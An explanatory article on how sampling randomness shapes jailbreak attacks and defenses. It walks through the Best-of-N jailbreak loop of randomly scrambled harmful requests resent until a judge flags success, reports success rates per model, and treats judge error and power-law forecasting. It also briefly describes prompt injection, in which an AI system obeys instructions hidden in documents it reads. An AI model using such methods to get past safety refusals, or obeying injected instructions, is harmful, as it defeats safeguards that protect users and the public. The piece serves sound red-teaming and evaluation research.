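# Random sampling in jailbreak attacks and defenses

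## Where randomness enters when a model answers a harmful request

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers one small piece at a time and usually pick each piece partly at random. The same question asked twice will normally get two different answers, though often only the wording changes. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Since a refusal is generated text like any other, chance affects it too, and a request that a model refuses on the first try may get an answer on the fortieth. Random sampling therefore plays a part in both attacks on language models and defenses against them.

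### How a model picks the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, including the user's prompt, a model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, give the formula in its usual form. A token with score z_i gets the probability

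exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. A piece of software called the decoder then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of scores for the next position.

Suppose that a user has sent a harmful request and that only two tokens are in the running for the first word of the answer. "Sorry" opens a refusal and has a score of 5.6. "Sure" opens a compliant answer and has a score of 1.0. At temperature 1 the two weights are exp(5.6) ≈ 270.4 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.7, so the refusal token gets 270.4 / 273.1, or about 99%, and the compliance token gets the remaining 1%. A higher temperature shrinks the gap between the scores before the formula compares them, and a lower one stretches it:

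| Temperature | Chance of "Sorry" | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token at every step instead, which is called greedy decoding. Decoders can also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, that set would contain only "Sorry", and the chance of "Sure" would fall from 1% to zero.

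In a real answer, no single token settles whether the model complies. Each token the decoder draws becomes part of the context for the next, so an early difference carries forward, and text that begins with "Sure" tends to go on complying. But a model can also open with a warning and then help anyway, or start to help and break off. Some models generate reasoning before the visible answer, which adds many more draws. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model cannot switch the reasoning off. Safety depends on the chance that the response as a whole is harmful, written p from here on.

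The decoder's draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two runs with the same seed, model, input and arithmetic will produce the same text. A provider could in principle use the same seed each time it receives the same prompt. An attacker who resent a refused prompt would then get the same refusal, at least as long as the arithmetic stayed the same.

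### Where else chance enters

Randomness can also come from the hardware that runs the model, the wording of the request, any safety check around the model, and the judge that scores the answer.

The hardware matters because the results of the arithmetic can vary in practice. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the variation in hosted services mainly to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, the batch size changes with traffic, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the scores only slightly, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a difference in the last digits may be enough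 to swap two tokens that are nearly tied for first place. Everything after the swapped token can then differ.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such case. A small model answered the same prompt with greedy decoding in five batch settings. Four outputs matched, but the fifth, from a batch of eight, diverged at the 58th token. The type and number of processors can also change the output, although *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this effect nearly disappears when the computation uses higher numerical precision. Users of commercial models often cannot control these factors. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on the company's older models, and its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default.

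This residual variation seems to change wording more often than refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests. At temperature 0, one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of the requests. The label on the response (refused, partly answered or answered) changed for 9.2% of requests, compared with 22.8% at temperature 1, and some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge rather than the model. Rounding can change the outcome when two values are nearly equal, but not when they are as far apart as 5.6 and 1.0 in the example above.

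An attacker can deliberately add randomness by changing the input. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) named a method in which the attacker sends up to N randomly altered versions of one harmful request and stops at the first success. The alterations, called augmentations, change the surface of the request but leave its meaning readable. Each version gives the model a new context and therefore produces new scores, so the answer can change between versions even under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding. Hughes and colleagues also saw outputs vary when they resubmitted an identical prompt at temperature 0, but they judged that rounding noise contributed little compared with the augmentations.

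Randomness can also enter through safety checks that a provider adds to the model's own refusals. Anthropic, for example, ships Claude Opus 5.5 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology that can decline a request. A safety check may compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The result is then a fixed verdict, meaning that the same input gets the same result every time, apart from rounding. A check may also be a language model that writes out its decision in words. If that model samples its tokens, the result is a sampled verdict, which can change even if the input stays the same. An attacker then has some chance of getting past the check just by trying again.

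The last source of randomness is the judge, the model or classifier that decides whether a response is harmful. Researchers use judges to count successful attacks, and an attacker who automates the work needs one to know when to stop. A judge can give different labels to the same response. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, at its default temperature, and looked at requests for which a model had given five character-for-character identical responses. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 to Llama 3.1 8B. A product can use the same kind of model as a safety check, so these figures also give a rough idea of how inconsistent its sampled verdicts might be.

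### One attempt and many attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fold most of these sources into one random trial. The attacker produces a prompt, the model responds, and the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. Each new attempt runs the whole chain again, independently of the earlier ones. Two measures of attack success follow, both taken over a set of harmful requests:

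- ASR@1, the attack success rate at one attempt, is the expected share of requests on which a single attempt succeeds. It is the same thing as per-attempt success averaged over the requests.
- ASR@N is the expected share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

For a single request with a fixed p, the link between one attempt and many takes two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 - p)^N. At least one succeeds in every other case, so the attacker's chance of success is

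1 - (1 - p)^N

(If the attacker alters the request at random each time, p is the average chance of a harmful response over all the versions that might come up.)

If the compliance token has probability p = 0.01 at temperature 1, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. With 100 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of success. With 500 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 0.0066, and the chance of success rises to about 99.3%.

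Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. If decoding is perfectly repeatable and the attacker changes nothing, a second attempt produces the same response as the first and adds no chance of success. If the provider closes an account after a few refused requests, N stays small, whatever p is.

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 500 attempts would still have about a 39% chance (1 - 0.999^500) of producing at least one apparent jailbreak, assuming the errors are independent. Results at large N therefore depend on careful checking, so Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response by hand.

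Substituting ASR@1 for p in the formula gives ASR@N only if all the requests have the same p. Suppose that a test set has 100 requests and an ASR@1 of 1%. If every request has a p of 0.01, 500 attempts on each would get answers to nearly all of them. But if the model always answers one request and never answers the other 99, ASR@500 is still 1%, because more attempts don't help on any request. Real sets fall somewhere in between, and the spread of p across requests determines how quickly an attack's success rate rises with more attempts.

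Even so, ASR@1 is the right measure of risk from ordinary users, who send a request once and accept the response. If a million users each send a request with a p of 0.01, about 10,000 of them will get a harmful response. An attacker who can retry, however, can easily discard refusals and keep the most harmful of N responses, so the average response is a poor guide to what the attacker will get.

Larsen found that 454 of 3,504 pairings of a request with a model produced at least one compliant answer in 20 tries. Among those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first compliant answer was two. This is a rough estimate from small models. It also leaves out the pairings that produced no compliant answer in 20 tries, where an attacker would need many more.

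Attackers use sampling by repeating a request, usually with small random changes, until a response gives them what they want. Defenders use it by drawing several responses to a prompt and returning the safest, or by answering several randomly altered copies of the prompt and following the majority. An attacker with N attempts needs only one success, but a defender who draws k samples on each attempt may be able to make p much smaller. At p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, which was almost certain in the example above, would fall to about 5%. Whether random generation favors the attacker depends on how quickly success grows with N on real models and how far a defender can reduce p with a practical number of samples.

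## Best-of-N jailbreaking: repeating a request with random changes

An attacker who wants to exploit chance needs a cheap supply of different attempts and a way to recognize the one that worked. Hughes and colleagues built both into a loop that a short program can run. The program starts from a plainly worded harmful request and then:

1. makes a new version of the request by applying random augmentations,
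2. sends that version to the target model,
3. passes the response to a judge, which labels it harmful or harmless,
4. stops if the judge reports a success or if it has used all N attempts, and otherwise goes back to step 1.

Every version starts from the original request and ignores the results of earlier attempts, so the 500th attempt is no better targeted than the first. Other automated attacks rewrite a prompt in response to each refusal, so later attempts depend on earlier ones. Best-of-N attempts on one request are much closer to independent trials with a fixed p, the conditions under which the formula 1 - (1 - p)^N holds. The attacker only needs a way to send prompts and read the answers, not access to the model's internals.

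For text, the program scrambles letters within words, changes capitalization at random and replaces a few characters with wrong ones. For models that accept images, it draws the request as text in random fonts, colors and positions. For models that accept speech, it varies the speed, pitch and background noise of a recording.

### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request on text models, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a human checked the ones it flagged. A response counted as a jailbreak if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. That is a fairly low bar, although the researchers say most of the successful responses were comprehensive.

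Running the whole attack many times to see how success depends on N would have been expensive. Hughes and colleagues instead ran it once per request and resampled the record. Suppose that a request first succeeded on attempt 2,000. The record then holds 1,999 failures and one success, and a random 100 of those attempts will include the success 5% of the time. Averaging over all the requests gives an expected ASR@100. The results for six text models were:

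| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

By comparison, sending each request once without augmentation worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one of the 159 requests (0.6%). It never worked on Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though the researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter.

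Of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts, 53% to 71% needed no more than 100 on the Claude and GPT models, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. On GPT-4o, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 added 25 percentage points to the success rate, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 14 more. The estimated cost of a run rose from about $9 for 100 attempts to about $870 for 10,000. Over much of the range, the success rate roughly followed a power law in N.

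Extra defenses made the attack less successful, but by less than their reputation suggested. Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan, adds further undisclosed defenses. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests to Cygnet, but this rose to 67% after the researchers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

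With 7,200 attempts, the success rate on GPT-4o was lower for images (56%) than for text (87%). With spoken requests, the rate ranged from 59% to 87% across four models. In the version published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Hughes and colleagues add that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

### Random inputs and random outputs

To see how much the augmentations and the sampling each contribute, Hughes and colleagues removed one at a time.

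The researchers first sent the same requests 500 times each at temperature 1 without any augmentation. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 augmented attempts succeeded on about 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which must therefore have been about 7%. For the other two highlighted models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was 3.5-fold on one and 22-fold on the other. The paper's text seems to swap these two models' success rates, since its cost table gives them the other way around. If the table is right, plain repetition succeeded on about 19% of requests on GPT-4o and 2.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating an unchanged request therefore sometimes works, but random changes make it work much more often.

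They then set the temperature to 0. With unchanged requests, 500 repetitions brought almost no improvement on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, as expected if a model gives nearly the same answer every time. With augmented requests, the attack still worked. Compared with temperature 1, its final success rate fell by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than half of that model's original rate. On some models, random changes to the input can therefore account for most of the attack's success, even without randomness in the output. Outside researchers cannot repeat this comparison on Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward, because those models accept only the default temperature.

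The most revealing test concerned the prompts that had already succeeded. If the attack works by stumbling on a version of the request that reliably defeats the model's training, the same version should work again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times and recorded how often it produced a harmful response:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
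| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The averages are about 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. The paper's summaries of the temperature 1 result range from 20% to 32%, so the table is the better guide. At temperature 0, most prompts either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. For the prompts that failed, the most likely response was a refusal. They had succeeded the first time because the decoder happened to sample a less likely one.

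A little arithmetic shows what a figure like 29% means. Let q be the chance that one particular version of a request gets a harmful response. It differs from version to version, and its average over all versions is p. The chance that a random version succeeds twice in a row is the average of q², so the chance that a version which has succeeded once will succeed again is

(average of q²) / (average of q)

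If every version had a q of 0.01, the ratio would be 0.01, and a successful prompt would be no better than any other. If one version in 100 always worked and the rest never did, p would still be 1%, but the ratio would be 1, and every successful prompt would be a reliable jailbreak. The measured results fall between these extremes. For example, if one version in 29 has a q of 0.29 and the rest have a q of 0, p is again 1%, and a successful prompt works again 29% of the time.

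It follows that 100 attempts are worth more when each uses a new version. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the number of versions and the number of responses to each version as separate quantities. If an attacker makes v versions of one request and asks for r responses to each, the chance of at least one success is

1 - [average of (1 - q)^r]^v

where the average runs over versions. In the example with one useful version in 29, the three ways of dividing up 100 attempts give very different results:

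| Versions | Responses to each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

An attacker who makes only one version will probably pick a useless one and then repeat it 100 times. Repeating the original request has the same weakness, because it also tries only one version. How much this matters depends on the model. Biroli's fits to five open models suggest that the chance of a harmful response varied greatly between versions of the same request in Llama 3.1 8B, while most versions had fairly similar chances in Gemma 2 9B. Most of his experiments added noise to the numerical form of the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model, but he found that the structure of his mathematical model also held for character-level changes.

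So the attack more often finds prompts that succeeded by chance than prompts that work reliably. This makes little difference to an attacker, who already has the response. It matters more to a defender who collects successful prompts and blocks them, because the next run of the attack will produce new ones. Testers who replay each successful prompt once on the same model should expect about 70% of them to fail, even though nobody has fixed anything.

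Hughes and colleagues also looked for patterns in the versions that worked, but found no significant relationship between the augmentations and the content of the request. When they asked models to describe the difference between successful and unsuccessful versions, the models did not identify one. The relative difficulty of requests was more consistent across models. When they ranked the requests by the number of attempts each had needed, the rankings for different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. The number of attempts for the same request often varied by orders of magnitude.

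Raising p makes the loop much faster, because the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/p when p is small. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a second jailbreak technique that on its own worked for 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination needed 218 attempts to match the standard loop's result with 6,000. Best-of-N results with weak augmentations are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a patient attacker could do.

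### How repetition multiplies the judge's mistakes

The judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If e is its false alarm rate, the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, then the chance of at least one apparent success in N attempts on a model that never produces anything harmful is 1 - (1 - e)^N. With e = 0.001 and N = 1,000, that is about 63%. A model that refused all 100 requests in a test set, every time, would seem to have answered about 63 of them. Keeping the chance of a false success to 1% at N = 1,000 would require a judge that wrongly flags only about one harmless response in 100,000. Confirming such a low error rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

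False alarms affect the hardest requests most. If a request has a p of 0.0001 and the judge has an e of 0.001, a false alarm is ten times as likely as a real success on any given attempt, so about ten out of eleven runs will stop at a harmless response. With the same judge, about 99 out of 100 runs on an easy request with a p of 0.1 would stop at a real success.

Hughes and colleagues saw several kinds of false alarm. Some responses restated the request in other words, some were too short to be useful, and some tried to decode the scrambled text instead of acting on it. The researchers filtered out the common patterns automatically before checking the rest. This checking is practical because the loop stops at the first flagged response for each request, so a reviewer reads at most 159 responses per model, out of as many as 1.59 million.

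But stopping early introduces an error in the other direction. If a reviewer overturns a flag, the request counts as a failure, even though the attack might have succeeded if it had continued. Hughes and colleagues attribute the leveling off of their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N to this error. Their hand-checked success rates are therefore probably somewhat too low.

A study from October 2026 shows how far the choice of judge can move a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, 100 times each. They did not change the requests at all, and they used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They then scored the answers in several ways:

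| Method of scoring | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model judging how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The first method counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text with a few words from the request. Even a check that passes only one useless response in 20 has a 99.4% chance of passing at least one of 100.

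When Nguyen and colleagues made each of the 50 requests only once, the same model gave no successful answers, whichever automatic method they used. If the manual review is roughly right, repeating the requests without changing the wording raised the success rate from zero to about 42%. The review was one author's subjective judgment, and nobody has independently checked the model judge's accuracy in this setting. Still, the manual and model judgments mostly matched when the researchers rechecked the cases the model judge had counted as successes. Part of the 100% success rate was real, but more than half of it was probably an artifact of the scoring.

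Nguyen and colleagues also found that these choices can change which attack looks strongest. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first among eight attacks, with a 96.0% success rate, when they checked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when they used the model judge. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English. In another experiment, the success rate of an attack based on fictional scenarios rose from 32% with one response per request to 66% with five. An attack based on rewriting fell from 64% to 16% when the researchers lowered its limit from 25 responses to five, which also reduced the number of starting points for its search. These changes reversed the order of the two attacks. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the scoring method.

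### What the evidence covers now

Recent replications of Best-of-N have used small open models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran 100 augmented attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests against three models from 2024, with no added defense:

| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% |
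| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% |

The attack is stronger on these models than it was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o two years earlier. The judge was a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Its labels matched human labels reasonably well but far from perfectly on a separate set of 100 responses.

Zhang and colleagues also found a mistake in their own earlier runs of a different attack. That attack produced the same prompt every time, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so 100 attempts were one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from small hardware effects. The problem was hard to see because every stored response was genuine. They now recommend counting how many of the N responses are distinct. In their main results, almost all of them were. A low count is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error, because a defense that answers every blocked prompt with the same canned refusal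 also lowers the count.

Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts per request, but again only on open models with at most 9 billion parameters. He left out frontier models, the most capable systems available, citing computing costs and providers' terms of service. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Best-of-N result on a frontier model released that year. The developers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have since replaced those models several times, so it would be a mistake to apply their 89% and 78% figures to current models.

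Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes outside firms' tests of the model and its cyber safeguards. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 150 attempts at each of a set of harmful cyber tasks and completed none of them. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts specific to that task. These are good results for the defender, but 150 attempts is few by the standards of Best-of-N. If each attempt at a task had a 1% chance of success, 150 independent attempts would all fail 22% of the time. Gray Swan's attacker may also have been much more or much less effective per attempt than random augmentations.

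The same system card gives a single-attempt figure for a much broader set of harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, 96.3% of the model's responses were harmless, so about 3.7% gave at least some help. Some of those were borderline, such as answers about drugs or disordered eating with more detail than the situation called for. The card has no results for repeated attempts on this test. After 100 attempts, the success rate could be anywhere from about 3.7%, if the risk is concentrated in a few requests, to nearly 98%, if it is spread evenly across all of them.

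In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for either model below an estimated $14,000. Best-of-N only has to succeed once on one request, so a model could do well on this leaderboard and still be jailbroken by someone who needs a single answer and can make thousands of attempts.

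Developers and testers have published more about repeated attempts at prompt injection, a different kind of attack. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping that an AI system working for someone else will read and obey them. The victim is the system's user, and the instructions need not ask for anything the model would normally refuse. These results can't be used to estimate jailbreak rates, but they show how quickly a small risk per attempt adds up on newer models.

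The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 in a Gray Swan benchmark. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% at 200 attempts. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

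Claude Opus 5 did much better on a newer benchmark, which draws on 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. Anthropic puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The results are only loosely comparable because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how prompt-injection success rises with repeated attempts, while OpenAI published a single score and Google and Meta published no such breakdown.

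Two more results from the Opus 5 system card show why a single-attempt success rate isn't enough. Without safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts in coding environments and 0.54% in tests where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. Despite these similar rates, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, but in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. If every coding scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40.

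## Why success grows roughly as a power law of the number of attempts

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 - p. Over a whole set of requests, Hughes and colleagues saw a much slower curve. Their results roughly fit

-log(ASR@N) = a N^(-b)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants that differ between models. This is a power law: multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left side by the same factor, 10^(-b), whether N goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41%, 63% and 78% at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts give values of 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase cuts the value roughly in half.

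When the success rate is high, -log(ASR@N) almost equals the failure share, 1 - ASR@N, which is the share of requests that still have no success after N attempts. At a success rate of 95%, for example, the two values are 0.051 and 0.05. In this range, the power law means that each tenfold increase in attempts removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures.

The pattern is regular enough for forecasting. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with a mean error of about 4.6 percentage points. An exponential forecast would have been much too high. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% of requests had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, whereas less than 0.01% would have remained if that share had kept shrinking at its average rate over the first 1,000.

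### Averaging over easy and hard requests

It is not obvious how exponential decay in failures on each request can produce a power law in the average over all requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues first checked that both patterns occur. They plotted each request separately using Hughes and colleagues' data on seven models, then did the same for small models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, where Brown and colleagues had found the same kind of power law in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Failure fell exponentially on the individual requests and problems, and the slower power law appeared only in the average.

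The explanation is that requests differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose that half the requests in a test set have a p of 0.1, a quarter have a p of 0.01, an eighth have a p of 0.001, and so on, with each harder group half as large as the one before. The table shows the share of all requests that would still have no success:

| p | Share of requests | No success after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
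|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.0001 | 6.25% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Lower | 6.25% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| All requests | 100% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Each group's failures disappear quickly once N is well above 1/p. By then, most of the remaining failures come from a harder group, whose failures have barely started to decline. The total number of failures halves with every tenfold increase in N, although no single group follows that pattern.

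Schaeffer and colleagues generalized this result. After N attempts, nearly all requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N have succeeded, while nearly all those with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that still fail is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N. If the share with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the failure share shrinks in proportion to N^(-b). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can appear only if the share with p below x shrinks in this way.

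If the values of p were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, for example, b would be 1, and ten times as many attempts would remove 90% of the failures. If no request had a p below some minimum, the failure rate would eventually fall exponentially. This explains why Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the text results, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke it on every request within their limit on attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

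The exponent depends on the set of requests as well as the model. A benchmark whose requests were all about equally hard for a model would not give a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pay attention to a striking pattern than to its absence.

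### A formula for the curve

Feng and colleagues derived the whole curve from one assumption, that the success chances across requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and the density at p is proportional to

p^(α - 1) (1 - p)^(β - 1)

A small α gives many requests a success chance close to zero, and a large β makes high success chances rare. The mean success chance is α / (α + β).

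To get the failure share, Feng and colleagues averaged (1 - p)^N over the Beta distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 - p)^N only changes the power of (1 - p) from β - 1 to β + N - 1, so the average has an exact solution:

failure share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The first bracket does not depend on N. The second is easiest to understand when α is a whole number. If α = 1, it equals 1 / (β + N), which is close to 1/N when N is large. If α = 2, it equals 1 / [(β + N)(β + N + 1)], which is close to 1/N². For any α, it approaches N^(-α), which gives

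ASR@N ≈ 1 - [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(-α)

The exponent b in Hughes and colleagues' fit therefore equals α, at least where the success rate is high enough for the two formulas to agree.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the average attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time. The table compares this uneven set with one in which every request has a p of exactly 9.1%:

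| Attempts | Uneven requests | Equal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |

The two sets would look identical in a test with one attempt per request. In the uneven set, about 30% of requests have a p below 1%, 12% have one below 0.1% and 5% have one below 0.01%. These requests limit the success rate at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts respectively.

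The same assumption explains why further attempts become less likely to succeed. An attacker with one request doesn't know its p, but each failure makes a low value more likely. After N failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + N). In the example, this is 9.1% at the start, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The chance falls because an easier request would probably have succeeded by then, although the request's own p stays the same. After many failures, doubling the total number of attempts gives about a 24% chance of success (1 - 2^(-0.4)), whether the attacker has failed 100 times or 10,000.

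A larger α means failures disappear faster as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, which contradicts their own formula. Their fits to real attacks gave α values from 0.15 to 1.44. Making ten times as many attempts removes about 29% of the remaining failures when α is 0.15, and 96% when it is 1.44.

The Beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for cases where some requests can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. If 10% of requests can never succeed, the curve levels off at 90%.

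### Forecasting from a small test

Estimating α doesn't require a long attack. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of recovering it. Fitting the distribution of success chances across requests gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the success curve. Feng and colleagues based a forecasting method, SABER, on a similar idea. A tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester then carries the measured failure share forward:

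failure share at N ≈ (failure share at n) × (n / N)^α

In the example with α = 0.4, a failure share of 26% after 100 attempts becomes 26% × (1/10)^0.4, or about 10.5%, after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They combined three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges, which made 12 cases. In each case they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure ASR@1,000 accurately. They then tried to predict it from random samples of 100 attempts.

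A simpler forecast, used for comparison, takes each request's observed success rate as its true p and puts it into 1 - (1 - p)^N. This goes wrong on hard requests, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, and its predicted success rate then stays at zero however large N is. The simple method missed the true ASR@1,000 by 12.04 percentage points on average, while SABER missed it by 1.66. The SABER paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.

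For random augmentation alone, SABER's average error was 2.8 percentage points and the simple method's was 19.0. SABER's largest error was also on this attack, where it predicted a success rate of 82.5% against GPT-4.1 mini with one of the judges and the true rate was 88.6%.

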